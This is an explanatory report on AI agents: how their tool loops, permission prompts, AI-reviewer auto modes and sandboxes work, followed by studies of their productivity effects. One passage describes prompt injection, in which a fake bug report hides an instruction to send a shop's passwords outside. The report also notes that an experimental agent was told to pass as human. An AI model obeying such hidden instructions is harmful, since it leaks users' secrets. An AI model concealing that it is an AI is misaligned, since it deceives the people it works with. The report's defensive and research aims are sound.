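# Working with AI agents: productivity gains and safety risks when language models take over multi-step tasks

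## What is an AI agent, and what does a person give up by handing it a task?

An AI agent is a language model with tools. A language model by itself, such as the one behind a chatbot, takes in text and returns text, and a person decides what to do with the answer. Tools let the model take actions, such as running a program, editing a file, opening a web page or sending a message. Each of these actions is a tool call, and a single task can take dozens. People use agents to sort email, answer customers and book restaurants, but mostly to write software. Software development was the first field to adopt them.

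There is no agreed definition of an AI agent. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, acknowledge this in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) and use roughly the definition above. Their colleague Hannah Moran gave a shorter one in a workshop that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) attended: agents are "models using tools in a loop".

Some companies also use the word "agent" for software that follows a fixed script and calls a language model at set points. In Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang call that a workflow and keep "agent" for a system in which the model directs its own steps. The difference matters to whoever supervises the system, because a programmer can read through every path of a workflow before it runs, but nobody, including the person who set the task, knows in advance what path an agent will take.

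Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub all sell agents. Their manuals are good evidence of how the products work but weaker evidence of how safe they are.

### The working loop

Suppose a programmer types "fix the failing tests" into Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. (Tests are small programs that check whether the main program behaves as it should.) According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the agent would probably run the tests to see which ones fail, read the error messages, find and read the relevant source files, edit them, and run the tests again.

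Generally, a person gives the model a goal, and the model makes a plan, which may be a written list or just a first step. The model then issues a tool call, the software around it carries out the call, and the model reads the result before choosing the next call. The loop ends when the model judges the task complete or needs something from a person, such as a password, permission, or a choice between two approaches. Developers often also set a hard limit, such as a maximum number of rounds.

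A person can also interrupt the agent. In Claude Code, pressing Escape cancels the running tool call, and a typed correction reaches the model before its next step. But the loop pauses for human input only if someone has designed it to.

Schluntz and Zhang call tool results the agent's "ground truth" because they show whether the work is progressing. If the agent misreads one result, it bases the next step on that mistake, and errors can compound over a long run. The agent's memory is also limited. The model works from a context window, which holds the conversation, the files it has read and the output of its commands. When the window fills up, Claude Code replaces the conversation with a summary, and Anthropic warns that the summary may lose detailed instructions from early on. A programmer who says "leave the payment code alone" once, at the start, can't count on the agent still having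 that instruction hours later. Anthropic advises putting lasting rules in a file that the agent loads at the start of every session.

### From bug report to customer

Software teams had a system of checks before agents arrived, and agents now work inside it. For example, a web shop might have a bug that applies a discount code twice if a customer presses the back button at checkout. Someone describes the problem in an issue, an entry on the team's shared to-do list. A developer opens a branch, a separate line of work where changes can't disturb the live code, and writes a fix there. The developer records the fix as one or more commits. Each commit is a bundle of related changes with a short description, and the team can reverse it later.

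The next step is a pull request, a proposal to merge the changes into the main code. Automated tests run on it, and colleagues compare the old and new code, ask for corrections, and eventually merge or reject the changes. Customers see the fix only in a release, which GitHub's *About releases* defines as a version that the team packages for other people to use.

### One bug, three arrangements

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) sorts AI coding tools into three generations, and fixing the discount bug would go quite differently with each.

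Autocomplete tools such as GitHub Copilot, which launched in June 2022, came before agents. To fix a bug that applies a discount twice, a developer using autocomplete finds the cause, opens the right file and starts typing. The tool suggests the next few lines, which the developer accepts or ignores, but the work before and after the typing doesn't change.

Synchronous agents began to spread in early 2025. With these agents, the developer describes a bug, and the agent looks for the cause, edits several files and runs the tests. The developer watches as it works, reads the intermediate output and approves changes. The developer is still responsible for getting the result into the main code.

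With an asynchronous agent, the developer assigns it an issue, much as they would to a colleague, and turns to something else. According to Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks*, the agent creates a branch and opens a draft pull request, which nobody can merge while it remains a draft. It starts a session on a remote machine, adds commits as it works, and requests the developer's review at the end.

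| Stage | Autocomplete | Synchronous agent | Asynchronous agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the cause | Developer decides where to look, and looks | Agent searches; developer watches and can redirect it | Agent decides and searches, usually unwatched |
| Writing the fix | Developer decides and types; tool suggests lines; developer checks each one | Agent proposes and edits; developer checks the edits as they come | Agent decides and edits; no person has checked yet |
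| Testing | Developer runs the tests and reads the results | Agent runs them; agent and developer read the results | Agent runs them and reads the results |
| Commit and pull request | Developer decides and acts | Developer decides; agent may help describe the changes | Agent does both |
| Review and merge | Colleagues check; a person decides | Colleagues check; a person decides | Developer checks for the first time, and decides |
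| Release | People decide, act and check | People decide, act and check | People decide, act and check |

The largest change is in the review row. A developer who has watched a synchronous agent work starts the review knowing why the code looks as it does. Someone who delegated the whole task has to work that out from the finished code or the agent's logs.

In practice, the last two columns overlap. Demirer and colleagues point out that Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can work in either mode, depending on the size of the task and how closely the developer supervises.

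As of September 2026, GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* describes an asynchronous agent that can research a body of code, write an implementation plan, fix bugs, add features and resolve conflicts between competing changes, in sessions of up to 59 minutes. The agent can also start on a schedule or whenever someone files an issue, so a developer doesn't have to start each run.

### Permission prompts, auto-approve and sandboxes

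The review catches problems in finished code but doesn't limit what an agent does while producing it. An agent with access to a developer's terminal can run any command the developer could. Two kinds of control apply while the agent is working.

A permission prompt is a request for a person's approval before the agent takes an action. In its Manual mode, Claude Code asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. With auto-approve, the agent acts without asking, either for all actions or for some class of them, such as file edits.

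Earlier in 2026, Claude Code asked for permission by default before every file edit and command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that this kept users from starting a large task and walking away. People who approve prompt after prompt may also stop reading them, which Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* calls approval fatigue.

Anthropic has since changed Claude Code's default. As of November 2026, interactive sessions in current versions start in "auto mode", according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. In this mode, a second AI model reviews most actions in the person's place and blocks those it classifies as risky. Anthropic says this does not guarantee safety and advises against using it in place of human review for sensitive operations. OpenAI offers a similar automatic reviewer for Codex, but approval requests go to the user unless the user changes the setting.

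The other control is the sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the agent can reach and damage. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that the sandbox determines what Codex can technically do, while the approval policy determines when it must ask. By default, Codex running on a developer's own machine can write only inside the current project and has no network access. It can work freely within those limits but must ask before going beyond them.

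A sandbox limits what an agent can access, but its owner must still allow whatever the task requires. Anthropic's *Sandbox environments* warns that a sandboxed agent with network access can still leak any data it can read. An agent that can write to the project can also damage it. When a user turns off permission prompts altogether, the sandbox is most of the protection that remains.

### Five roles for the user

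Settings like these differ from product to product, so a common scale helps. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and they name each level after the role left to the user. To illustrate each level, they ask the same agent, with the same tools, to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

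1. **Operator.** The user plans the research and does most of it. The agent suggests search terms, summarises a report on request and completes lines of code.
2. **Collaborator.** The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work. Both write in a shared document, and the user can take over the agent's part at any moment.
3. **Consultant.** The agent plans and carries out the work but comes back for advice, for instance on which literature deserves a closer look. The user can comment, pause the work and ask for changes, but may have no way to take over.
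4. **Approver.** The agent shows its plan for information only. It returns when it is stuck, needs a password, or wants a signature on something consequential. Where the agent at the previous level would ask what kind of report the user wants, this one picks a format and asks for a yes or no.
5. **Observer.** The user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch. The agent makes every decision and delivers a finished report.

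The names "consultant" and "collaborator" can be misread because Feng and colleagues use them for the person, while an older scale by Morris and colleagues uses them for the AI. The survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces the older scale.

Their main claim is that an agent's autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a program that can only call a calculator has high autonomy if it runs all day in the background unsupervised. They support this with a worked illustration, not an experiment, but it seems right. Claude Code's permission modes support it too, since a user can raise or lower the autonomy of the same model with the same tools by pressing two keys.

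Real products don't fit neatly into one level. The developer who hands over the discount bug is close to an observer while the agent works, but has far more power once the pull request arrives, because they can demand revisions or reject it. An agent's level is also a limited guide to its risk. Feng and colleagues give the example of one agent that can earn money by itself and another that needs a simple approval first. If the user would approve anyway, the risks are similar.

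### What each check buys

The user spends less time and sees less with each step down the list. Each check the user removes saves time but also removes a chance to catch an error or an attack.

How much a person gives up by handing over a task varies a good deal. An approval prompt that nobody reads takes time and catches nothing, so removing it loses little. Feng and colleagues also acknowledge that a user's intervention can make the result worse when the material is too complex for the user to follow. The loss depends heavily on whether later checks can still help. If the agent botches an edit to a shop's checkout page, a reviewer may still notice, and Claude Code can rewind the file. If it deletes the shop's order records and there is no backup, the review comes too late. Claude Code's undo function covers only file changes, not databases or deployments. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic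 AI* (2026) makes the general point that designers can choose whether a person must approve an action, but whether anyone can undo it depends on the action itself.

What the check is supposed to catch also matters, and Willison separates two problems. An agent may do damage by mistake, such as deleting real orders when told to delete test orders. Or an outsider may hijack it through prompt injection, by hiding instructions in material that the agent reads. For example, a "customer" could file a bug report about the discount code that contains a buried instruction to send the shop's passwords to an outside address. Willison worries more about prompt injection. In both cases the developer wants the right outcome, so showing the developer what the agent is about to do at least has a chance of preventing the damage.

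A third source of harm is the user. Anthropic lists cyber espionage among the ways people already use agents. Someone who uses an agent to steal the customer list from a rival's web shop will grant every request for approval, so any check has to come from someone else, such as the company that runs the model or the people who defend the rival's systems.

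## Do people produce more and better content with an agent?

People accept less checking of an agent's work because they expect to get more done. There is decent evidence that they do get more done when producing advertisements, stories and other content, but most of it comes from studies of chatbots rather than agents. Few experiments have randomly assigned people to work with agents. One of the first tested an agent on advertising, and its results support a weaker conclusion than its headline number suggests.

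### One person and an agent, or two people

In October 2024, Ju and Aral ran the experiment reported in *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2026). They recruited Americans through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies, and randomly assigned each person to work with another participant or with an AI agent. Each team had 40 minutes to make as many ads as it could for a think tank's annual report. Each ad had a headline, a main text, a description and an image. Participants earned $9 and could win a $100 prize, with chances that depended on the number and quality of their ads. The final sample was 2,234 people, who made 11,024 ads.

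The teams worked on Pairit, a platform the researchers built for the experiment. It has an ad editor on one side and a chat window on the other, and both partners see every change as it happens. The agent ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Every ten seconds, the software prompted the model to either act or wait, and gave it the current ad, a screenshot of the image, the chat so far and a record of its earlier actions. The agent could send messages, edit any of the text, and either choose one of seven stock images or generate a new one with OpenAI's DALL-E 3. It could do everything a human partner could except submit an ad.

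The agent's instructions required it to consult the person before acting, which makes it a synchronous agent, close to the "collaborator" level on the scale by Feng and colleagues. No participant handed over a campaign and came back to a finished one, so the results don't cover asynchronous agents. The instructions also told the agent to pretend to be human, and participants didn't learn who their partner was until afterwards.

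People who worked with the agent submitted 50% more ads per person. The per-person count matters because a human-human team has two workers and a human-AI team has one.

| | Human-human teams | Human-AI teams |
|---|---|---|
| Number of teams | 493 | 1,258 |
| People per team | 2 | 1 |
| Ads per team | 7.62 | 5.78 |
| Ads per person | 3.85 | 5.78 |

Two people together made more ads than one person with an agent, so the agent's advantage appears only in ads per person. Human teams were also at a disadvantage because both partners had to confirm each submission, while a person with an agent could submit alone.

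More importantly, nobody in the experiment worked alone, as Ju and Aral acknowledge. A person without a partner might have made three ads in 40 minutes, or six. If six, the agent added nothing to the count, and the 50% only measures how much two strangers slow each other down. The figure is much more useful to a manager who wonders whether an agent could replace one member of a two-person team than to someone who works alone and wonders whether an agent would speed them up.

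A chatbot study includes the missing comparison, but for quality rather than volume. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company. The journal version, published in June 2026, covers 791 employees, who each spent a day on a real product problem from their own business unit. Some worked alone and some in pairs of one researcher and one commercial specialist, and half of each group had a chatbot built on GPT-4. Expert judges, who didn't know who had used AI, scored the solutions.

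Compared with people who worked alone without AI, pairs without AI scored about 6% higher, individuals with the chatbot almost 10% higher, and pairs with the chatbot about 10% higher. The chatbot clearly helped people who worked alone. The gain for pairs was smaller and not statistically significant, so it could easily be due to chance.

The chatbot also seems to have made people worse at choosing. Everyone wrote down five ideas and developed one. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about half the time, and people with AI about 37% of the time. The ideas chosen with AI were still better, because all five were better. Procter & Gamble gave money to the Harvard institute behind the study, and one author had been a paid consultant to the company. This conflict of interest is milder than an AI vendor's would be, since Procter & Gamble doesn't sell chatbots.

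### Better text, worse images

Ju and Aral recruited another 1,168 people to rate the ads on seven-point scales. Text from human-AI teams scored 0.32 points higher than text from human teams, but their images scored 0.14 points lower. Raters were equally likely to say they would click on either kind of ad.

Some of the text advantage may come from agents filling in fields that human teams left blank, which is useful but isn't the same as writing better. The raters scored whether the text was "present, clear, relevant, and engaging", and participants with an agent were 15 to 17 percentage points more likely to have completed each text field.

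To explain the image results, Ju and Aral suggest that GPT-4o was good at producing text but poor at judging what catches the eye, whereas two people could argue about pictures until they found one they both liked. They did not test this explanation directly. They call the uneven pattern a "jagged frontier", a term from earlier research for AI doing well at one task and badly at a closely related one.

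The age of the model limits these results more than any others in the study. GPT-4o and DALL-E 3 were current in 2024, and Ju and Aral expect AI to get better at choosing and designing images. The worse images are therefore the finding most likely to be out of date, and the size of the text advantage may also have changed. A newer agent could also do far more between messages than one that has to ask before each edit. The lack of a comparison with people working alone would be just as much of a problem with any model.

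### What the ads did on X

In January and February 2025, Ju and Aral ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X. They grouped the ads into 400 campaigns of five and gave each campaign its own set of postcodes, so that campaigns wouldn't compete for the same audience. X displayed the ads 4.9 million times.

Ads from the two kinds of team did about equally well. There was no significant difference in the share of viewers who clicked, the cost of each click, or how long people then spent reading the report. But the 4.9 million views produced only 7,546 clicks, fewer than four per ad, so the test could have missed a difference of a few per cent in either direction.

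Each extra point in the quality rating for text was associated with a click rate about 3.5% higher and a reading time about 5.5% longer, although the reading-time result weakens if the analysis weights every view equally instead of every ad. Each extra point for the image was associated with a cost per click about 18 cents lower, against an average of $7.53. The image result was only marginally significant, and not even that once the analysis included the type of team. The results therefore support the claim that the agent's text wins clicks, but give little support to the claim that humans' images save money.

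The evidence supports only a small advantage for the agent in text, about a third of a point. Ju and Aral estimate that this was worth 1% more clicks. At X's average click rate, 100,000 views bring in around 140 clicks, so the better text would add one or two.

If the average ad is no better, having 50% more ads doesn't by itself get an advertiser with a fixed budget more clicks. Extra ads help if the advertiser can test many and keep the best. But such a test works best when the ads differ from one another, and ads made with the agent differed less.

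### How people worked with the agent

People wrote less and gave more instructions when they worked with an agent. They sent 56% more messages than participants with a human partner and made 73% fewer direct edits to the text. The share of their messages that concerned the task, such as a request for a picture of a professional at a desk, was 24% larger. People with a human partner sent a larger share of social and emotional messages, such as an apology for going to get coffee.

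People working with an agent also delegated 17% more of the work, an increase of only about eight percentage points. Ju and Aral measured delegation as the share of the text that the partner wrote, which has to average 50% between two humans and was 58% with the agent. They identified the agent's writing by edits that added more than ten characters at once, so if a person pasted in a sentence, they would probably have credited it to the agent.

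Participants delegated more as they learned what the agent could do. In the minutes after a participant praised the agent's work, the agent's share of the text rose by 6.6 percentage points, while praise between humans had no such effect.

Ju and Aral argue that this directive way of working partly explains the gains, but the evidence for this is weaker because they randomly assigned partners, not working styles. In human teams, people who chatted more socially produced more ads, and people who stuck to the task produced fewer. With an agent, this pattern reversed, but only slightly for the number of ads. Based on the paper's coefficients, a participant who sent only task messages would make about half an ad more per session than one who sent none. The link with quality was stronger, at roughly a third of a point for text and a quarter of a point for images.

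The same caution applies to the effect of knowing that the partner is an AI. Although the agent had instructions to pass as human, 94.5% of its partners recognised it as an AI. Those who did sent more messages and kept more to the task, and they may have delegated slightly more. But very few people were fooled, so the comparison group is small. Ju and Aral also point out that people who are comfortable with AI may both spot it more easily and use it better, in which case recognising it would not itself cause these differences.

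### Can people keep their work from sounding the same?

Ju and Aral used embeddings to measure how similar the ads were. An embedding represents a text as a long list of numbers, with texts of similar meaning and style placed close together. They averaged the embeddings of all the ads in each condition and measured how far each ad was from that average. Ads made with the agent were much closer to their group's average than ads made by human teams, and people who delegated more of the writing produced more typical ads.

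Their participants had little reason to stand out, though, since the prizes rewarded quantity and quality. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, tested whether giving people a reason to stand out makes a difference. The writers in this study used a GPT-5 Mini chat assistant, not an agent. It appeared beside a text editor, and the writers decided what to use.

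In the first trial, 200 people wrote a short story, and in the second, 400 people wrote a 100- to 125-word pitch for a digital camera. Jo and Raghavan gave half of the writers in each trial the assistant and required them to use it at least once. They also varied the bonus. Half of the writers competed for a limited number of rewards for originality, and the others earned a bonus if their text met a quality standard.

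The assistant's unedited writing was very repetitive, and many of its stories opened with the narrator waking up somewhere. Most writers asked for at least one complete draft, but few accepted it as it was. By the embedding measures, the first drafts were on average 43% more alike than the texts people submitted. Editing removed much of this similarity, but on 19 of 28 comparisons, the finished texts of people with AI were still significantly more alike than those of people without it.

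The originality bonus narrowed the remaining gap in variety. On six of seven measures in the camera trial, writers with AI who competed on originality produced more varied pitches than those paid for quality. The differences in the story trial were in the same direction but not significant. In both trials, writers with AI who competed on originality still produced less varied work than people who wrote alone. Some of the bonus's effect may come from competition itself, because only the originality bonus involved a contest.

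The extra variety seems to have come from people's own writing. In the camera trial, 87% of the three-word sequences in the typical writer's final text came from the assistant when writers were paid for quality, compared with 67% when they were paid for originality. In the story trial, writers competing on originality spent up to 50% longer on their prompts, with little gain in variety. People who had used AI more tended to copy more of its text and produce more similar work. These comparisons are exploratory, and people chose for themselves how much to copy.

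Texts written for the originality bonus scored somewhat lower on technical quality, according to an AI judge that Jo and Raghavan checked against a human on a sample of the stories. But among texts with the same quality score, those written for the bonus were often still more varied than the others, so sloppier writing doesn't fully explain the variety.

Story writers with the assistant took 18.6 minutes on average, about 10% less than the 20.6 minutes taken by those without it. But people who want distinctive work have to do much of the writing themselves, which is the work delegation is supposed to save them. This conflict would probably be sharper with an asynchronous agent, because the person has fewer chances to step in. None of these studies tested this, and Jo and Raghavan warn that agents that draft and revise on their own initiative could change the results in ways their study design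 can't predict.

### Does more content have more effect?

Producing more content does not always mean having more effect, just as writing more code does not always mean that more software gets used. The clearest evidence comes from Change.org, a website where anyone can start a petition. In 2023 the site added a tool that turns a short description of a cause into a full draft. The tool does one job at the press of a button, so it is neither an agent nor an open-ended chatbot, but it changed petition writing on a very large scale.

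The tool became available in the United States, Britain and Canada eleven weeks before it did in Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) uses that delay as a natural experiment. Petitions in Australia had followed the same trends as those in the other countries until then, so the researchers could use Australia to estimate what would have happened elsewhere without the tool. This method measures the effect of having access to the tool, whether or not a writer used it. The researchers estimate that over half of the petitions written with access were AI-generated.

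The median petition grew by about 54 words, from 110. Its vocabulary became more varied and its reading level rose by one and a half school grades. Independent raters found petitions from after the launch considerably better written and more persuasive than earlier ones. The average similarity between petitions also rose by 23%.

None of this won petitions more support. The share that received at least one comment within 30 days fell by 2.5 percentage points, with a margin of error from a 6.4-point fall to a 1.3-point rise. The tool may therefore have had no effect or done some harm, but it is unlikely to have helped much. The share of petitions reaching ten signatures didn't improve either. The number of petition writers stayed in line with earlier trends, so there was no sign that an easier start drew in people who wouldn't otherwise have written one.

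Corpus and colleagues also followed people who wrote more than one petition. Among those who wrote their first without the tool and their second with access to it, the share receiving a comment fell from 40.5% to 35.7%. But people who had access both times saw a drop at least as large. Second petitions tend to do worse in general, so it is hard to isolate the tool's part in the decline.

Corpus and colleagues offer three possible reasons why better-written petitions might not do better. The tool may improve the wording without adding the local knowledge that makes a cause convincing, and titles did become less specific after it was introduced. Readers may suspect that AI was used and trust the petition less. Or writers may feel that the petition is less their own and put less effort into sharing it, which matters because petitions depend heavily on promotion outside the petition site.

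Good writing predicted a petition's success before the tool was introduced, but afterwards the relationship was weak or even reversed. One plausible explanation is that good writing used to be a sign of a committed author, who would also go and find signatures, and that the tool let people write well without that commitment. If so, a model that writes even better wouldn't help petitions much.

A separate experiment gives some support to the second and third explanations. Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work* reports on surveys of 1,511 people in the United States and 2,117 in the Netherlands. Participants all rated the same three slogans for a campaign to get people to drink more water. The researchers told half the participants that a marketing professional had written the slogans and the other half that AI software had.

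People who believed that AI had written the slogans found them less creative and less persuasive, as the suspicion explanation would predict. They also found the task very slightly less meaningful, by 0.07 standard deviations. The effect on effort was larger. About 26% of participants accepted an invitation to suggest a slogan of their own, and the AI label lowered that share by 3.4 percentage points, a relative drop of around 13%.

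However, nobody in the Brookings experiment worked with an AI, and reading a label is very different from making something with a tool. The Procter & Gamble employees who used one for most of a day reported more enthusiasm and energy than colleagues without it, but *The Cybernetic Teammate* measured their enthusiasm that day, not whether they felt the work was their own. Settling whether the Change.org tool made petition writers care less would require data on how often they shared their petitions.

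## How much faster do coding agents make software developers?

Coding agents probably make developers faster now, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much. Recent figures range from 4% less time per task in a randomised trial to an apparent 13-fold speedup for one person. Both come from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), which studies what AI systems can do and doesn't sell agents. Much of the gap exists because the researchers counted different people and tasks and defined "faster" differently.

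### The trial that found a slowdown

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) asked 16 experienced developers to do their ordinary work, with AI on some tasks and without it on others. The developers contributed to open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

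Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. This method is called task-level randomisation. Each developer works both with and without AI, so the result doesn't depend on whether the AI users happen to be better programmers. Because the tasks were listed before the coin flip, developers couldn't improve the result by splitting one job into three pull requests or by writing longer code.

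When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool, or none. They mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and ran it with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their own time, including time spent on corrections after a colleague's review.

The trial covered 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. Tasks took 19% longer with AI than without it (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39% longer). The raw difference was 34%, but random assignment happened to put slightly harder tasks in the AI group. Becker and colleagues used the developers' own predictions to correct for that.

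Before starting, the developers had predicted the opposite, that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after finishing they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists predicted a 39% cut, and machine-learning experts predicted 38%. The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest, but they misjudged how AI affected their speed.

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible causes of the slowdown, using screen recordings, interviews and comparisons between groups of tasks, and found some evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, so they may have used it where it didn't help. They knew their code so well that AI had little to add, and they slowed down more on the tasks they knew best. The projects were large and complicated, and the AI lacked the unwritten knowledge that long-time maintainers took for granted. Its output was also unreliable. Developers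 accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output.

A separate experiment gives some idea of how much cleanup the agents' code needed. METR (2025) had an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt tasks of this kind alone. Its code passed the tests written by the projects' maintainers 38% of the time, but none of the 15 pull requests METR reviewed by hand was ready to merge.

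Lack of practice doesn't seem to explain much of the slowdown, because developers who had used Cursor before slowed down about as much as newcomers. AI may instead have led developers to do more than the task required. They wrote 47% more code per predicted hour when they had it, although those who reported doing extra work slowed down less than the others. With only 16 participants, the trial was too small to separate these causes.

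Becker and colleagues warn against applying their result to small new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI may well have saved time even then. The tools they tested are also nearly two years old, so the 19% slowdown is a poor guide to current agents. The gap of about 40 percentage points between developers' perceived and measured speed matters more today than the slowdown itself, because much of the later evidence relies on people's own estimates.

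### Why the second trial gave a weak answer

METR began another trial in August 2025, as open-source developers were starting to use agents such as Claude Code and Codex. In February 2026, METR (2026) reported results from more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of whom had been in the first trial.

| Trial | Developers | Time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
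| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

An 18% cut in time would let someone finish about 22% more tasks in the same hours. But both newer intervals include the possibility of no effect, and METR considers the data only very weak evidence of how much the speedup has grown.

The main problem is a selection effect, because many of the people and tasks with the most to gain from AI stayed out of the trial. Participants had to do about half their tasks without AI, and a growing share of developers refused to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them by hand. One said they avoided issues that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. If that estimate was right, the trial missed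 tasks on which AI would have saved 90% of the time.

METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more people from taking part. Some participants were less likely to finish a task if the coin flip barred them from using AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others started an agent and worked on something unrelated while they waited, which made it hard for them to say how long the first task had taken.

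METR concludes that its figures are probably a lower bound on the true speedup. The missing people and tasks are a convincing reason to think so, though METR also thinks that only a minority of each were missing, which limits the bias. The unreliable time records support the conclusion less clearly, because a developer working on two tasks at once could record too much or too little time for each. The lower bound is also uncertain because the intervals are wide.

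Based on conversations with participants, METR believes that developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier. This is very plausible given how much the agents had improved, but METR's first trial is a good reason to discount what developers say about their own speed.

### Time saved on work that wasn't worth doing

Some developers also told METR that they had started choosing tasks that suited an agent. This makes "time saved" hard to interpret, even if everyone records their hours perfectly.

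Suppose a developer spends seven hours of an eight-hour day on work that AI doesn't speed up. In the remaining hour, an agent builds a sales dashboard that would have taken 20 hours by hand. Without the agent, the day's output would have taken 27 hours, so measured by time, the developer worked more than three times as fast. The gain in value is smaller, because nobody had thought the dashboard was worth 20 hours of work. If it is worth as much to the company as two hours of ordinary work, the day produced nine hours' worth of value instead of eight, a gain of about 12%.

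METR (2026) calls a job like this a "Cadillac task", and calls the general shift towards work that AI makes cheap task substitution. It distinguishes three measures of "uplift", the gain from AI:

- **Uplift on old tasks** takes the work people did before they had AI, and divides the time it took by hand by the time it would take with AI.
- **Uplift on new tasks** is the same ratio for the work people choose to do once they have AI.
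- **Uplift in value** is the value of what someone produces with AI, divided by the value of what they produced without it.

In METR's main example, an engineer spends an eight-hour day on four documents and four pull requests, each taking an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request, and the engineer switches to four documents and eight pull requests. The old workload would now take six hours instead of eight, an uplift of 33%. The new workload takes eight hours but would have taken 12 without AI, an uplift of 50%.

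The uplift in value lies between the two, depending on how well extra pull requests can substitute for documents. If value is the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, it rises from 4 to about 5.7, or 41%. The three measures differ more as AI gets better at one kind of work. If a pull request takes five hours by hand and one hour with AI, the measures are 67%, 124% and 200%.

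Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) prove in *Formal Uplift* that the measures always fall in this order, assuming that people choose the most valuable mix of tasks they can do in the time they have, and that doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much.

With AI, the engineer in the example could have kept the old mix and produced a third more of everything, but chose four documents and eight pull requests instead, so the new mix must be worth at least a third more than the old one. Before AI, the engineer could have produced two-thirds as much of everything in the new mix, but chose four documents and four pull requests instead, so the new mix can be worth at most one and a half times as much as the old one.

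With Cadillac tasks, uplift on new tasks can overstate the gain in value by any amount. One of the two authors began building personal apps with Claude Code once a model could produce a working app in one go. Work that would have taken months now took him minutes, but he had hardly ever bothered to write such software before, which suggests it wasn't worth much to him.

The proof also assumes that people know where AI speeds them up, and the developers in the first trial didn't. If people shift to tasks where AI only feels faster, the order may not hold, as METR acknowledges. The tasks in METR's trials probably fall between the old and new workloads, because developers chose them without knowing whether they could use AI.

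### Estimates from transcripts

Trials become more expensive as developers grow less willing to work without AI, so METR has also tried estimating time savings from records of agents at work. A METR researcher collected 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026. To estimate how long each person spent, the researcher counted the ten-minute windows in which they typed at least one message. A language model then read a condensed version of each transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful parts by hand.

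Dividing the second figure by the first gave time savings of between about 1.5 and 13 times, depending on the person. METR calls these a soft upper bound on the real gain, and there are good reasons to think it is much smaller. A check of eight pull requests by one staff member found that the person would not have done three and a half of them without AI. Those accounted for about 47% of the estimated time by hand. In an internal survey at Anthropic, staff put the share of such work at 27%.

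The model also tended to overestimate how long work takes by hand, though its estimates were on average within a factor of two or three of the 34 human estimates METR compared them with. When several staff members estimated their own speedup for a few days, every answer was lower than the figure from the transcripts, even though people's estimates in the first trial had been too high. The method may also miss time that people spend reading an agent's output without typing anything, which would further inflate the estimated savings.

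The figures also cover only the hours people spent with Claude Code. Someone who codes four times as fast for half the day and sits in meetings for the other half is 2.5 times as fast overall, without accounting for the value of the work.

The person who saved the most time ran more than two agents at once on average, while nobody else averaged much more than 1.5. METR's trials assigned tasks one at a time, so they may have missed gains from working in parallel. But the extra tasks people give to a second or third agent may be the least important.

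Epoch AI, a research group, applied a similar method to public code. It had three language models estimate how long each pull request that 41 core contributors had merged into OpenAI's Codex project would have taken by hand. In the second quarter of 2026, the work merged on 8% of contributors' active days would have taken an estimated total of more than 24 hours, up from 2% a year earlier. The 2% figure is based on only about two days out of 101, but the share also rose steadily from 1% in late 2025.

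These contributors were building their project's own agent, so they are not typical developers. The models' estimates agreed well on which pull requests were biggest but poorly on the number of hours. For the median pull request, the highest estimate was two and a half times the lowest. Epoch AI also treats its results as an upper bound, because engineers without AI would have built less or built something different.

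### What workers say about speed and value

METR tried to separate speed from value in a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. About a quarter were software engineers, and the rest included researchers, doctoral students, founders and managers. To measure speed, METR asked how much longer their recent tasks would have taken without AI. Its questions about value included how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them.

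The median answer for speed was three times, while the medians for value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question, as one would expect if people spend some of their time on Cadillac tasks. Answering the same question for three dates, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and predicted that it would do so by 2.5 in March 2027.

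The 2025 figure is hard to reconcile with METR's first trial, which found a slowdown in the same months. Both results could be right, since the two groups did different work. But developers in the trial believed they were working faster when their measured times showed no gain, and a survey has no measured times to check such reports against.

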